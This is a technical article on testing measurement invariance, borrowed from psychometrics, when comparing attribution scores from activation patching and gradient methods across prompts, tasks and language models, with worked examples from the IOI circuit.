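# Measurement invariance tests for comparing attribution scores across prompts, tasks and models

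## Attribution scores and the three levels of measurement invariance

An attribution score measures how much one internal part of a neural network contributed to a chosen output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their answers, compute thousands of these scores and often compare them across prompts, tasks and models. Measurement invariance is the condition under which these comparisons make sense. The idea comes from psychometrics, the theory of psychological and educational testing, where the same problem of comparability arises when people in two countries fill in the same questionnaire.

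Suppose an attention head, one of the many small units inside a language model, scores 0.4 on a grammar task and 0.8 on a geography task. The head may matter twice as much for geography, but the two scores alone can't establish that. Every part of the model might score higher on the geography task because the output there changes more easily, or the scoring method might add a constant amount on one task and not on the other. To compare the scores, one has to know how they relate to the importance they are meant to measure, and whether that relation is the same in both tasks.

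### How researchers compute the scores

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLP blocks all add their outputs to a shared running sum, the residual stream, from which later layers take their input. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the output of any part can therefore influence any later part, not just the next layer. So researchers draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output can reach another. A component is whatever receives a score: a head, an MLP block, an edge between two of them, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a separate algorithm has extracted from the model).

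Scoring a component requires a task, which in Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) consists of pairs of prompts and a metric. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour of interest. For example, a competent model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The corrupted prompt has the same form but calls for a different answer, as when "The key on the cabinet" leads to "is". The metric reduces the model's output to one number. To choose its next word, a model computes a logit, or raw score, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no fixed zero. The difference between two logits has one because the added amount cancels out, and a common metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". In *How to use and interpret activation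 patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) regard this difference as a natural unit for transformers, since each component's addition to the residual stream corresponds roughly to an addition to the logit difference.

Activation patching is the most direct way to get a score. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves each component's activation, meaning the numbers it puts out. Then comes a run on the clean prompt, with one component's activation overwritten by its saved value and everything downstream left to react. The score is the patched output minus the clean output:

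$$S_c = m(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c') - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $m$ the output metric, $a_c$ the activation of component $c$ on the clean prompt, and $a_c'$ its activation on the corrupted one. If the clean logit difference is 3.0 and patching a head lowers it to 2.6, the head's score is −0.4. The minus sign means the head's clean activation raises the logit difference relative to its corrupted one. Researchers who care only about the size of the effect drop the sign and report 0.4. To score a component on a whole task, researchers usually average over many prompt pairs.

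Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the score in this way. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the opposite convention. They start from the corrupted run, insert a clean activation, and measure how much performance recovers. The same component can get different scores under the two conventions. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one of them in a clean run gives a score of zero, because the other still works, while restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back and gives a large score.

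A score also depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching always measures a component's part in the difference between two prompts. To find where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching in activations from a prompt about the Louvre. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead pick out the components that track the language.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards, already has 32,491 edges. Gradient methods get round this by estimating the effect of a patch without carrying it out. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the metric:

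$$S_c \approx (a_c' - a_c)^\top\, \nabla m(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla m(x)$ measures how fast the metric changes at the clean prompt as the signal along the edge changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all edges at once. However, the estimate is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate when the metric is flat at the clean prompt and steep further away.

Hanna and colleagues therefore average the slope over several points between the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients:

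$$S_c \approx (a_c' - a_c)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts as lists of numbers, because two sentences can be blended only in that form, and $K$ is the number of points, five in their experiments. Suppose a component's activation is a single number that rises by 2 under corruption, and the slopes at the five points are −0.5, −0.4, −0.1, 0 and 0, where the last point is the clean prompt. Plain edge attribution patching uses only the last slope and returns 0. The integrated version multiplies the average slope, −0.2, by 2 and returns −0.4.

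Researchers often use the scores to pick out a circuit, a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, for instance by keeping the edges with the largest scores. Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit reproduces when the rest is ablated, that is, knocked out. Hanna and colleagues knock out the rest by giving every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation, and then compute

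$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean logit difference is 3.0, the corrupted one is −3.0 and the circuit reaches 2.4, faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 0.9. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a ratio of the same form, where 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the full model's logit difference. Faithfulness describes a whole circuit, but a single component's score has no built-in upper reference point, which is partly why scores of 0.4 and 0.8 are hard to interpret.

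### The factor model

Psychometricians deal with hard-to-read numbers by writing down how each number depends on the thing they want to know. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, use a questionnaire about immigration. Respondents in Germany and the United States state how far they agree that immigrants should be welcome, should get support on arrival, and should receive encouragement to come. Answers run from 1 (fully agree) to 7 (totally disagree), so a high answer signals opposition. Nobody observes the opposition itself. The model treats it as a latent factor, an unobserved quantity that shows up, imperfectly, in all three answers. For any one of the questions there is an equation per country:

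$$\text{Germany:}\quad x = \tau_{G} + \lambda_{G}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$
$$\text{United States:}\quad x = \tau_{U} + \lambda_{U}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

The observed answer is $x$, and the question that produced it is an indicator. The factor $\eta$ is the respondent's opposition to immigration. The loading $\lambda$ is the change in the answer per unit change in opposition, so a question barely related to that attitude has a loading near zero. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected answer from someone whose $\eta$ is zero. A bluntly worded question has a higher intercept because even mild respondents balk at it. The error $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects a particular answer, such as a misreading or a bad mood, and it averages to zero. The expected answer plotted against $\eta$ is a straight line with slope $\lambda$ and intercept $\tau$.

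For attribution scores, $x$ is a score, and a task, prompt set or model takes the place of a country. The analyst has to choose what takes the place of respondents and questions. One option is to treat components as respondents and attribution methods as questions, with $\eta$ as the component's causal importance.

The standard definition of measurement invariance appears in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, a presidential address to the Psychometric Society, which credits it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. In the notation above it reads

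$$F(x \mid \eta, g) = F(x \mid \eta)$$

for all values of $x$, $\eta$ and $g$, where $g$ is the group and $F$ the probability distribution of the score. Once the latent value is known, the group makes no further difference to the score. A German and an American who are equally opposed to immigration have the same chance of ticking 5. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply the definition to language models that sit human personality tests, where the groups are people and models. Applied to attribution, it requires that two equally important components have the same distribution of scores, whichever task each of them comes from.

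The definition always refers to particular groups. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between men and women and yet not be invariant once the researcher splits each sex by age. Likewise, attribution scores could be invariant between two tasks but not between the easy and hard prompts within one of them.

### What each level permits

Full invariance is demanding, and psychometricians approach it in steps, each adding a requirement. The invented numbers below are expected answers to one question for respondents with three degrees of opposition. The German line stays the same, while the American line takes three forms.

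| Opposition (η) | Germany: 3 + η | U.S., same line: 3 + η | U.S., higher intercept: 4 + η | U.S., lower loading: 3 + 0.5η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Configural invariance requires only that the same indicators reflect the same factor in every group. Researchers judge it with fit indices, which measure how closely the model reproduces the data. All three American columns could pass. But researchers can't compare amounts at this level, as Leitgöb and colleagues stress. This is because doubling everyone's $\eta$ in one country and halving the loadings there leaves every predicted answer unchanged. The unit of the factor is therefore a convention that the researcher fixes separately in each country, and configural invariance doesn't ensure that the two units are equal. In the last column, a one-point gap between two Americans'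 answers reflects two units of opposition, while a one-point gap between two Germans' answers reflects one.

Metric invariance adds equal loadings: $\lambda_G = \lambda_U$ for every question. A one-unit increase in the factor now has the same meaning in both countries, as *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, puts it. This makes spreads comparable. If the errors on two questions are unrelated, the covariance of the answers (how far they rise and fall together) is

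$$\text{Cov}(x_1, x_2) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2\, \psi$$

where $\psi$ is the variance of the factor. With the same $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in both countries, a covariance twice as large in Germany means that the variance of opposition is twice as large there. Unstandardised associations become comparable too, for instance how many units opposition rises per year of age. ("Unstandardised" means that the figure stays in the factor's own units and is not rescaled by each country's spread.) For attribution scores, metric invariance would let a researcher say that importance varies more from head to head in one task than in another. It would not support the claim that heads are more important on average in that task.

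That claim needs scalar invariance, which adds equal intercepts. The average answer in a country is $\tau + \lambda\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average of the factor. If only the loadings are equal, the gap between the two countries' average answers is

$$(\tau_G - \tau_U) + \lambda(\alpha_G - \alpha_U)$$

and the average answers to this question cannot reveal how much of the gap comes from opposition and how much from the intercepts. The column with the higher intercept shows the trouble: Americans answer one point higher than Germans who hold exactly the same view. Under scalar invariance the first bracket vanishes, and what remains is a real difference in the level of the factor.

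Even scalar invariance does not quite meet Meredith's definition, which covers the whole distribution of scores and not just the average. Strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances, comes much closer. Psychometricians disagree about whether it matters. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, consider it necessary, while Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies leave it out because it has no direct bearing on comparisons of the factor's level. Its importance probably depends on the use, since errors average out of a mean but still affect which individuals are selected by their scores. Meredith's examples are hiring and admissions, where equally qualified applicants have unequal chances if scores are noisier in one group. Keeping only the components above a cut-off is also a form of selection, and noisier scores would let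 more unimportant components into the circuit.

### Comparable scores and equal scores

Invariance guarantees only that comparing groups' scores is meaningful. Leitgöb and colleagues note that the scores themselves may be equal or unequal. For example, Germans may score higher than Americans on a perfectly invariant questionnaire about opposition to immigration because they really are more opposed to it. Where invariance fails, equal scores can hide a real difference.

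The same goes for the head that scores 0.4 on grammar and 0.8 on geography. Leaving error aside, its importance on each task is $(x - \tau)/\lambda$. If both intercepts are 0 but the loading is 1 for grammar and 2 for geography, its importance is 0.4 on both tasks. If both loadings are 1 but the intercept is 0 for grammar and 0.4 for geography, its importance is again 0.4 on both. If both loadings are 1 and both intercepts are 0, the head matters twice as much for geography. But scalar invariance would also hold if both intercepts were 0.2, and then the importances would be 0.2 and 0.6, a ratio of three. Scalar invariance is therefore enough to show that the head matters more for geography, but showing that it matters twice as much also requires a factor whose zero means no importance, and an intercept measured from that zero.

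## Choosing the cases, indicators and contexts for the test

Each attribution score is specific to a component, a prompt, a method and a model. Before testing for invariance, the analyst has to decide which of these to treat as the case, which as the indicator and which as the context. In a cross-country survey, the cases are respondents, the indicators are questions and the contexts are countries. The test needs several measurements of each case. These choices determine what the latent factor means, and therefore what conclusions a passed test would support.

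Researchers who test language models psychometrically have the same difficulty. Sühr and colleagues (2026) report no consensus on whether a model is an individual or a population, and argue that researchers should not settle the question ad hoc. An early assignment of roles appears in a computer vision paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), which studies methods for marking the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. It treats the classifier as the person being tested, these saliency methods as a battery of tests, and the images as raters. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts this scheme. Both papers use it to study reliability, meaning whether parallel measurements agree, but neither compares groups.

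For a test of invariance, two assignments make sense:

| | Methods as indicators | Components as indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Case | a component, such as an attention head | a prompt |
| Indicator | an attribution method | a component |
| Factor | the component's causal importance | how strongly the prompt engages a mechanism |
| Typical question | Do heads matter more for geography than for grammar? | Do long sentences engage the agreement circuit more than short ones? |
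| Components matched between models? | no | yes |

### Components as cases, methods as indicators

In the methods-as-indicators design, each row of data is a head, and each column holds the heads' average scores under one attribution method. Under the factor model, a single quantity, the head's causal importance, raises or lowers all the scores in its row together. A method's loading is the change in its score for each one-unit change in importance. The design suits questions about populations of components, such as whether importance varies more across heads in one model than in another.

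The test only requires using the same attribution methods on each model. The components don't have to match, so the heads of two models can differ in number and function. Similarly, a survey of Germans and Americans doesn't need to pair each American with a similar German.

The supply of cases is limited. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a test that uses heads as cases has at most 144 per context. Edges are far more numerous, but many of them share a node, so their scores are not independent. When the contexts are two tasks in one model, the same heads appear in both groups, but the standard multi-group model assumes separate samples. The analyst should instead treat the data like a panel survey, in which the same people answer twice, and let each method's errors correlate between the tasks.

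Existing studies already provide most of the data needed for the test. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) covers six ways of knocking out the same component and correlates the resulting single-component scores across methods. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), where a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This dataset lacks only a second task or model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) also applies six attribution methods to one model. It treats the variability between them as a problem to overcome, but in a factor model that variability is useful because it shows how far the methods differ in loadings, intercepts and errors.

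### Prompts as cases, components as indicators

The components-as-indicators design keeps the scores of each prompt instead of averaging them, with a row for every prompt and a column for every head. For example, the *Case Study* of the IOI circuit on Mechanistic Validity, a website of standards for judging claims about circuits, describes heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 of GPT-2 small as "name movers", which copy the correct name to the output. The number before the point is the layer. If a prompt engages this mechanism strongly, all the name movers should get large scores on it, and the factor is whatever makes their scores rise and fall together. The design could show that one set of prompts engages the mechanism more than another.

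Within one model, head 9.9 is the same indicator in both prompt sets. To compare models, the analyst has to match components before running the test, because head 9.9 of another model may do something unrelated.

Prompts are easy to produce, so the number of cases is rarely a problem, but the cases must differ in how strongly they engage the mechanism. A thousand prompts from one template, with only the names changed, may differ too little. Sühr and colleagues had this problem when they gave GPT-4 a 60-item personality test 100 times. They had to drop 18 items because the answers never varied. Variation can also come from the wrong source. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality tests to 13 small language models under different personas and with trivially different prompts. For a substantial share of the items, prompt changes that didn't alter the meaning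 explained more of the variation than the personas did. If a template's wording moves all the heads' scores together, a factor analysis will pick up the effect of the wording, and the analyst may label it engagement.

Invariance tests assume what psychometricians call a reflective model, in which the factor produces the indicators, as opposition to immigration produces answers to a questionnaire. In a formative model, the indicators make up the factor, as income and education make up socio-economic status. If "engagement" is only a name for the total contribution of several heads, it is formative. The heads' contributions then don't have to rise and fall together, and the invariance tests don't apply.

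Heads in a circuit also act on one another. In the IOI circuit, some heads suppress the repeated name and pass their output to the name movers, so an unusual score in the earlier heads carries over to the later ones. Backup name movers become active when a researcher knocks out the primary ones. Some of the covariance between heads therefore comes from the circuit's connections, whatever the prompt. The methods-as-indicators design avoids this problem and is probably safer when either design would answer the question.

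### Counting degrees of freedom

Both designs need at least four indicators. The reason lies in the degrees of freedom, which are the number of observed statistics minus the number of free parameters. A model with none can reproduce any data, so its good fit is no evidence. Newsom (2025), in *Factorial Invariance Example*, gives the formula for variances and covariances alone. With the averages added, it becomes

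$$df = g\left[\frac{v(v+1)}{2} + v\right] - p$$

where $g$ is the number of contexts, $v$ the number of indicators and $p$ the number of free parameters.

With three indicators, each context supplies nine statistics: six variances and covariances and three averages. The one-factor model also has nine parameters: three intercepts, three error variances, the factor's variance and two loadings. The analyst fixes the third loading at 1 to set the factor's unit and the factor's average at 0 to set its origin. With no degrees of freedom left, the model fits exactly, as a straight line fits any two points, unless the solution contains an impossible value such as a negative variance.

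A fourth indicator makes failure possible. If $c_{12}$ is the covariance of indicators 1 and 2, and errors are unrelated, a single factor implies

$$c_{12}\,c_{34} = c_{13}\,c_{24} = c_{14}\,c_{23}$$

because each product equals the four loadings multiplied together, times the square of the factor's variance. With loadings of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 2 and a variance of 1, for example, all three products are 0.8. Real data can break either of the two equalities. Two equalities in each of two contexts give the configural model its four degrees of freedom. The full count for four indicators and two contexts, assuming separate samples, is:

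| Model | Observed statistics | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Metric | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Scalar | 28 | 18 | 10 |

The configural model has 12 parameters per context: three loadings, four intercepts, four error variances and the factor's variance. Under metric invariance, both contexts share the same three loadings, which reduces the total by three parameters. Scalar invariance also replaces the eight intercepts with four shared ones but lets the factor's average differ in the second context, so the total falls by another three.

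Some analysts set the unit by fixing the factor's variance at 1 and estimating all four loadings. When they constrain the loadings to be equal across contexts, the loadings also set the unit in the second context, so the variance there has to be freed. The constraint removes four parameters and the freed variance adds one, so the net reduction is still three. Klopp (2023) states the rule as "Apply the scaling restriction in one group only!" and proves that, if analysts follow it, their choice of scaling method doesn't affect the test statistic. An analyst who leaves both variances at 1 gets eight degrees of freedom instead of seven, and has also tested whether importance varies equally in the two contexts, which metric invariance doesn't require. Readers can catch such mistakes by recounting the degrees of freedom, as *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* does for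 published psychological studies.

With three indicators and two contexts, the configural, metric and scalar models would have 0, 2 and 4 degrees of freedom. The metric and scalar models could still fail, but they would build on a one-factor model that would fit any data. Five indicators would give 10, 14 and 18 degrees of freedom.

### Indicators that share errors

This count assumes that the methods' errors are unrelated, but two gradient methods have related errors. Edge attribution patching and its integrated version multiply the same change in activation by a slope, and both rely at least partly on the slope at the clean prompt. If the metric is flat there, both tend to underrate the same components, and this shared error makes them agree regardless of the components' importance. The errors can be severe. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), attribution patching scores correlated negatively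 with measured patching effects near the end of training.

Suppose four methods all have loadings of 1 and the factor's variance is 1, so every covariance should be 1. Two are gradient methods whose errors have a covariance of 0.5, which raises the covariance between their scores to 1.5. If the methods are split into two pairs and the pairs' covariances are multiplied, the three possible splits give products of 1.5, 1 and 1. A one-factor model requires these products to be equal, so it doesn't fit, even though all four methods measure importance. The analyst can fix this by letting the two gradient methods' errors covary. This adds one parameter per context, which with two contexts leaves 2, 5 and 8 degrees of freedom for the configural, metric and scalar models.

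Using three gradient methods and one patching method is more misleading, because the model's fit doesn't reveal the problem. If each pair of gradient methods has a covariance of 1.5 and each pairing of a gradient method with the patching method has a covariance of 1, all three products of covariances equal 1.5 and the model fits perfectly. But the estimated loadings are about 1.22 for the gradient methods and 0.82 for patching, when the true values are all 1. The factor has shifted towards whatever the gradient methods have in common. This could easily happen in practice, since four of the six methods in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* rely on gradients.

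Methods that overwrite activations have common faults too. Li and Subramani list several values that researchers substitute for a component's activation, including zero, the average over other inputs, and a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss. All of them can push later layers into states that ordinary text would not produce. Prompts are another source of shared error. If every method runs on the same 100 prompts, one odd prompt can shift all of a head's scores. The analyst can prevent this by drawing a separate random sample of prompts for each method.

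The least entangled set of indicators would probably combine one gradient method, one patching method, a score computed from the model's weights alone, and direct logit attribution, which measures what a component itself adds to the logits. This set still isn't ideal, because direct logit attribution misses heads that affect the logits through later heads, so it may not reflect the same factor as the other indicators.

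Mechanistic Validity recommends looking for shared method effects with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which psychologists have used since 1959. The matrix crosses several circuits with several methods. Scores from two methods on the same circuit should agree more than scores from one method on two different circuits. If they agree less, the scores reflect the method more than the circuit. The site's own matrix for the IOI circuit is nearly empty, with an estimated overlap of 0.61 between patching and weight analysis and question marks for every comparison with another circuit.

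### The Mechanistic Validity proposal

Mechanistic Validity, whose formal specification for measurement is dated 16 May 2026, also has the most direct proposal so far for testing measurement invariance in this field. Its page *F07 — Measurement Invariance* concerns faithfulness and gives the example of two circuits that both score 0.85, one on IOI and the other on subject–verb agreement. If IOI prompts vary less, 0.85 may be easier to reach on IOI, and the two circuits would not be equally good. The cases in this proposal are circuits, and the contexts are tasks or prompt distributions.

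The page gives the usual equations for configural, metric and scalar invariance but recommends a different test, in which researchers rank the circuits by faithfulness in each context and correlate the rankings. A correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance, 0.7 to 0.9 as partial invariance, and anything lower as a violation.

A rank correlation tests a weaker condition than metric invariance. Suppose three circuits score 1, 2 and 3 in one context and 10, 11 and 30 in another. The rank correlation is 1. If each circuit is equally good in both contexts and the scores contain no error, metric invariance allows the two sets of scores to differ only by a constant, so the gaps between neighbouring circuits must be the same. But the gaps are 1 and 1 in the first context, and 1 and 19 in the second. Unequal loadings can't explain this either, because no straight line takes 1, 2 and 3 to 10,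 11 and 30.

The test can also report a violation when the measure is invariant. A circuit that handles names well may handle verb agreement badly. A perfectly invariant measure would then rank the circuits differently on the two tasks, and the proposal would count that as a violation. Invariance is a condition on cases with the same value of the factor, and a correlation between raw scores doesn't hold that value constant. A factor model couldn't fix the current design, because the design has only one indicator, faithfulness, and one observed variance can't determine a loading, a factor variance and an error variance at once. The page also mentions an analysis of differential item functioning, a psychometric check on whether an item behaves differently in two groups among cases at the same overall level. That would be much closer to an invariance test.

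Other pages on the Mechanistic Validity site set different pass conditions. *Criterion M2 — Invariance* requires that a classifier trained on the weights of GPT-2 small beat chance on another model, and that scores not differ significantly between prompt templates. *Measurement Validity* requires that scores on matched circuits in models of different sizes differ by no more than their standard deviation across random seeds. The conditions on templates and model sizes require equal scores, although invariance requires only comparable ones. With a small enough sample, scores would also pass the significance test almost automatically.

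The site's guide to measurement theory states that comparisons between models need at least metric invariance. It then calls full testing "a substantial undertaking" and suggests subtracting the score of an untrained version of each model instead. Subtraction may remove a difference in intercepts, but it doesn't change the loadings, which must be equal for metric invariance.

The Mechanistic Validity home page and invariance pages list no author for the proposal, and there appears to be no accompanying paper. The invariance page names a script and gives a command for running it on three tasks, but includes no results. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives verdicts on 13 claims by other researchers. It rates the IOI circuit "Partial" for invariance because the circuit stays the same when the order of the names changes. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a full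 multi-group factor test on attribution scores.

### Whether an exact effect needs a factor model

One possible reason is that researchers see no need for it. Psychologists infer an attitude from answers, but researchers compute a patching effect directly. Once they fix the prompts, the replacement activations and the metric, the calculation gives the same number every time, and that number is the effect. A factor model therefore seems to add an unnecessary hidden cause.

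This objection is correct for claims about output effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) hold that interventions such as patching support claims about how an edit changes a behavioural metric over a set of prompts. If patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.4 on some grammar prompts and by 0.8 on some geography prompts, the effect in logits is twice as large on the geography prompts, and this comparison doesn't involve a latent factor.

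However, researchers often want to say more than that. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which data can settle a causal claim. The papers repeatedly offered ablation effects or faithfulness as causal support without stating these assumptions. Saying that a head is more important for geography similarly goes beyond the computed effect.

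A head's importance can't be defined simply as the exact effect of ablating it, because that effect depends on the ablation method. The six methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* can give six different but correct values for the same head. Li and Subramani point out that zero, a common replacement value, is arbitrary with respect to the model. The case study in *Mechanistic Validity* cites work by Miller and colleagues in which the IOI circuit's faithfulness falls from 87% under mean ablation to below 50% under other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any interpretation.

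A researcher could define importance as the effect under one named procedure. This definition is consistent, but "important" then means only "has this effect", and the score implies nothing about what another procedure would find. Importance could instead mean something that all reasonable procedures measure to some degree. That is a latent factor, and comparing it between contexts requires knowing the loadings and intercepts. The same argument applies to engagement, which no single head's score defines.

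The factor model also makes an assumption. Under the definition of validity that Sühr and colleagues adopt, the attribute must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the scores. They add that machine learning researchers can check this more directly than psychologists can, because they can intervene on the model. For example, one could halve a head's output weights and see whether every method's score falls. If the configural test fails, that would be evidence for the objection that the methods don't reflect a single importance and that only claims about particular effects are justified.

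### The precedent of personality tests

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave human personality tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting, mostly by asking each language model to play different personas, then fitted the factor models that psychologists use for people. On the comparative fit index, where 0.95 or more is acceptable, a factor model with three sub-scales per trait reached 0.90 for humans but no more than 0.55 for GPT-4. A version with an extra factor for the tendency to agree fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but produced no solution for any language model. The researchers concluded that the test is not invariant between humans and language models. They did not run a multi-group test of loadings, because that requires an acceptable fit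 within each group.

Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability coefficient, was high for GPT-4, at 0.92 compared with 0.87 for humans. Indicators can agree closely without reflecting the intended factor. This is another reason not to treat a high rank correlation as strong invariance.

The 2026 paper compares humans and GPT-4 on a single item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. The item's standardised loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 for humans and 0.25 for GPT-4, so the trait explains about 36% of the variance in human answers and 6% in the model's. Standardised loadings depend on how much each group varies, so the gap suggests a failure of metric invariance but is not a strict test of it.

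*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 14 model variants reproduced the correlations between human personality scales but exaggerated them, even after a correction for measurement error. Finding a strong common factor also doesn't show what it represents. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in models' scores across 45 questionnaires, and that it partly tracked how socially desirable the answers were. Attribution methods could have a similar problem. A head whose activations change a lot between the clean and corrupted prompts may score high under most methods, and a good fit alone would not show whether the common factor is importance or the size of that change.

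## Putting the scores in the same units

Before testing for invariance, the analyst should check that the scores in both contexts are in the same units. The units depend on the output measured, what it is divided by, and the method of averaging over prompts and tokens. If these choices differ between contexts, loadings and intercepts can differ for reasons unrelated to the components.

### The output metric

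A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two answers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) convert GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task, about 3.5, into odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name. One extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, however confident the model already was.

The logit difference also ignores components that raise both names' logits equally, which helps when studying how the model chooses between them. But it can rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. The model usually favours the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt, so a patch that only damages the model can look as if it restores the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer separately as well.

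The log-probability of a single answer suits tasks with no obvious wrong answer to subtract. It also reflects competition from the whole vocabulary, which can be considerable. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI circuit, found that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name on 99.3% of prompts, but that the correct name's average probability was only 49%. However, a log-probability can't rise above zero, so it has little room to increase once the answer's probability is close to 1.

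Probabilities are easier to explain, and researchers can add them up when a task has many correct answers. But because probabilities cannot fall below zero, they can hide components that work against the correct answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes such a case on IOI. Corruption cut the probability of the correct name to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, which pushes against the correct name, scored −0.022 and missed the detection cut-off of −0.027, two standard deviations below the mean. The same experiment detected the head when the logit difference was used instead.

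The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the clean one. It is useful when no short list of answers captures the behaviour, though it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. If the researcher starts from the clean prompt, helpful and harmful heads both get positive scores, because patching either kind moves the output away from the clean one. For small logit changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. For a two-way choice at even odds, doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 logits quadruples the divergence from 0.00125 to 0.005.

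Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. The logit difference is probably the best default for comparisons between contexts if both tasks have a clear right and wrong answer.

### The same effect on confident and uncertain prompts

Probabilities cause a further problem for comparisons because they don't rise in a straight line with the logits. For a choice between two answers with logit difference $z$, the probability of the correct one is

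$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

The second expression is the slope, the change in probability per unit of logit difference when the effect is small. The slope of the log-probability is $1-p$.

| Probability of the correct answer | Slope of logit difference | Slope of log-probability | Slope of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
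| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

A head that adds 0.1 to the logit difference therefore adds about 0.025 to the probability on a prompt where the probability starts at 0.5, but only about 0.005, a fifth as much, where it starts at 0.95. With log-probabilities, the effect on the second prompt is a tenth as large. If a model does better on grammar than on geography, its heads will tend to get lower probability scores on grammar even when they add just as much to the logits. Larger effects can differ even more. Heimersheim and Nanda note that 2 extra logits may add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point.

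The metric can also change which parts of a model look important. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares MLP effects at the last and middle tokens of the subject. The total effect at the last token was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. Dividing by a constant can't reconcile these results, because it leaves every ratio unchanged.

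### Dividing by the total effect

Logit differences also depend on the scale of a model's logits. Suppose a second model's logits are all 1.5 times larger than the first's. Both models always give the same top answer, but the second model's logit differences, and therefore its patching scores, are 1.5 times larger. Integrated gradients attributions scale in the same way because the method satisfies an axiom called linearity. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a model with outputs twice as large gets attributions twice as large.

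The larger scores reflect the second model's greater confidence. In a two-way choice, a logit difference of 3 means a probability of 95%, and 4.5 means 99%. But these scores are misleading for comparing how the effect is distributed among each model's heads. For that comparison, researchers divide each score by the total effect, which is the clean output minus the corrupted output. A patch that moves the logit difference by 2 out of a total of 4 in the first model moves it by 3 out of 6 in the second, so its share is 0.5 in both.

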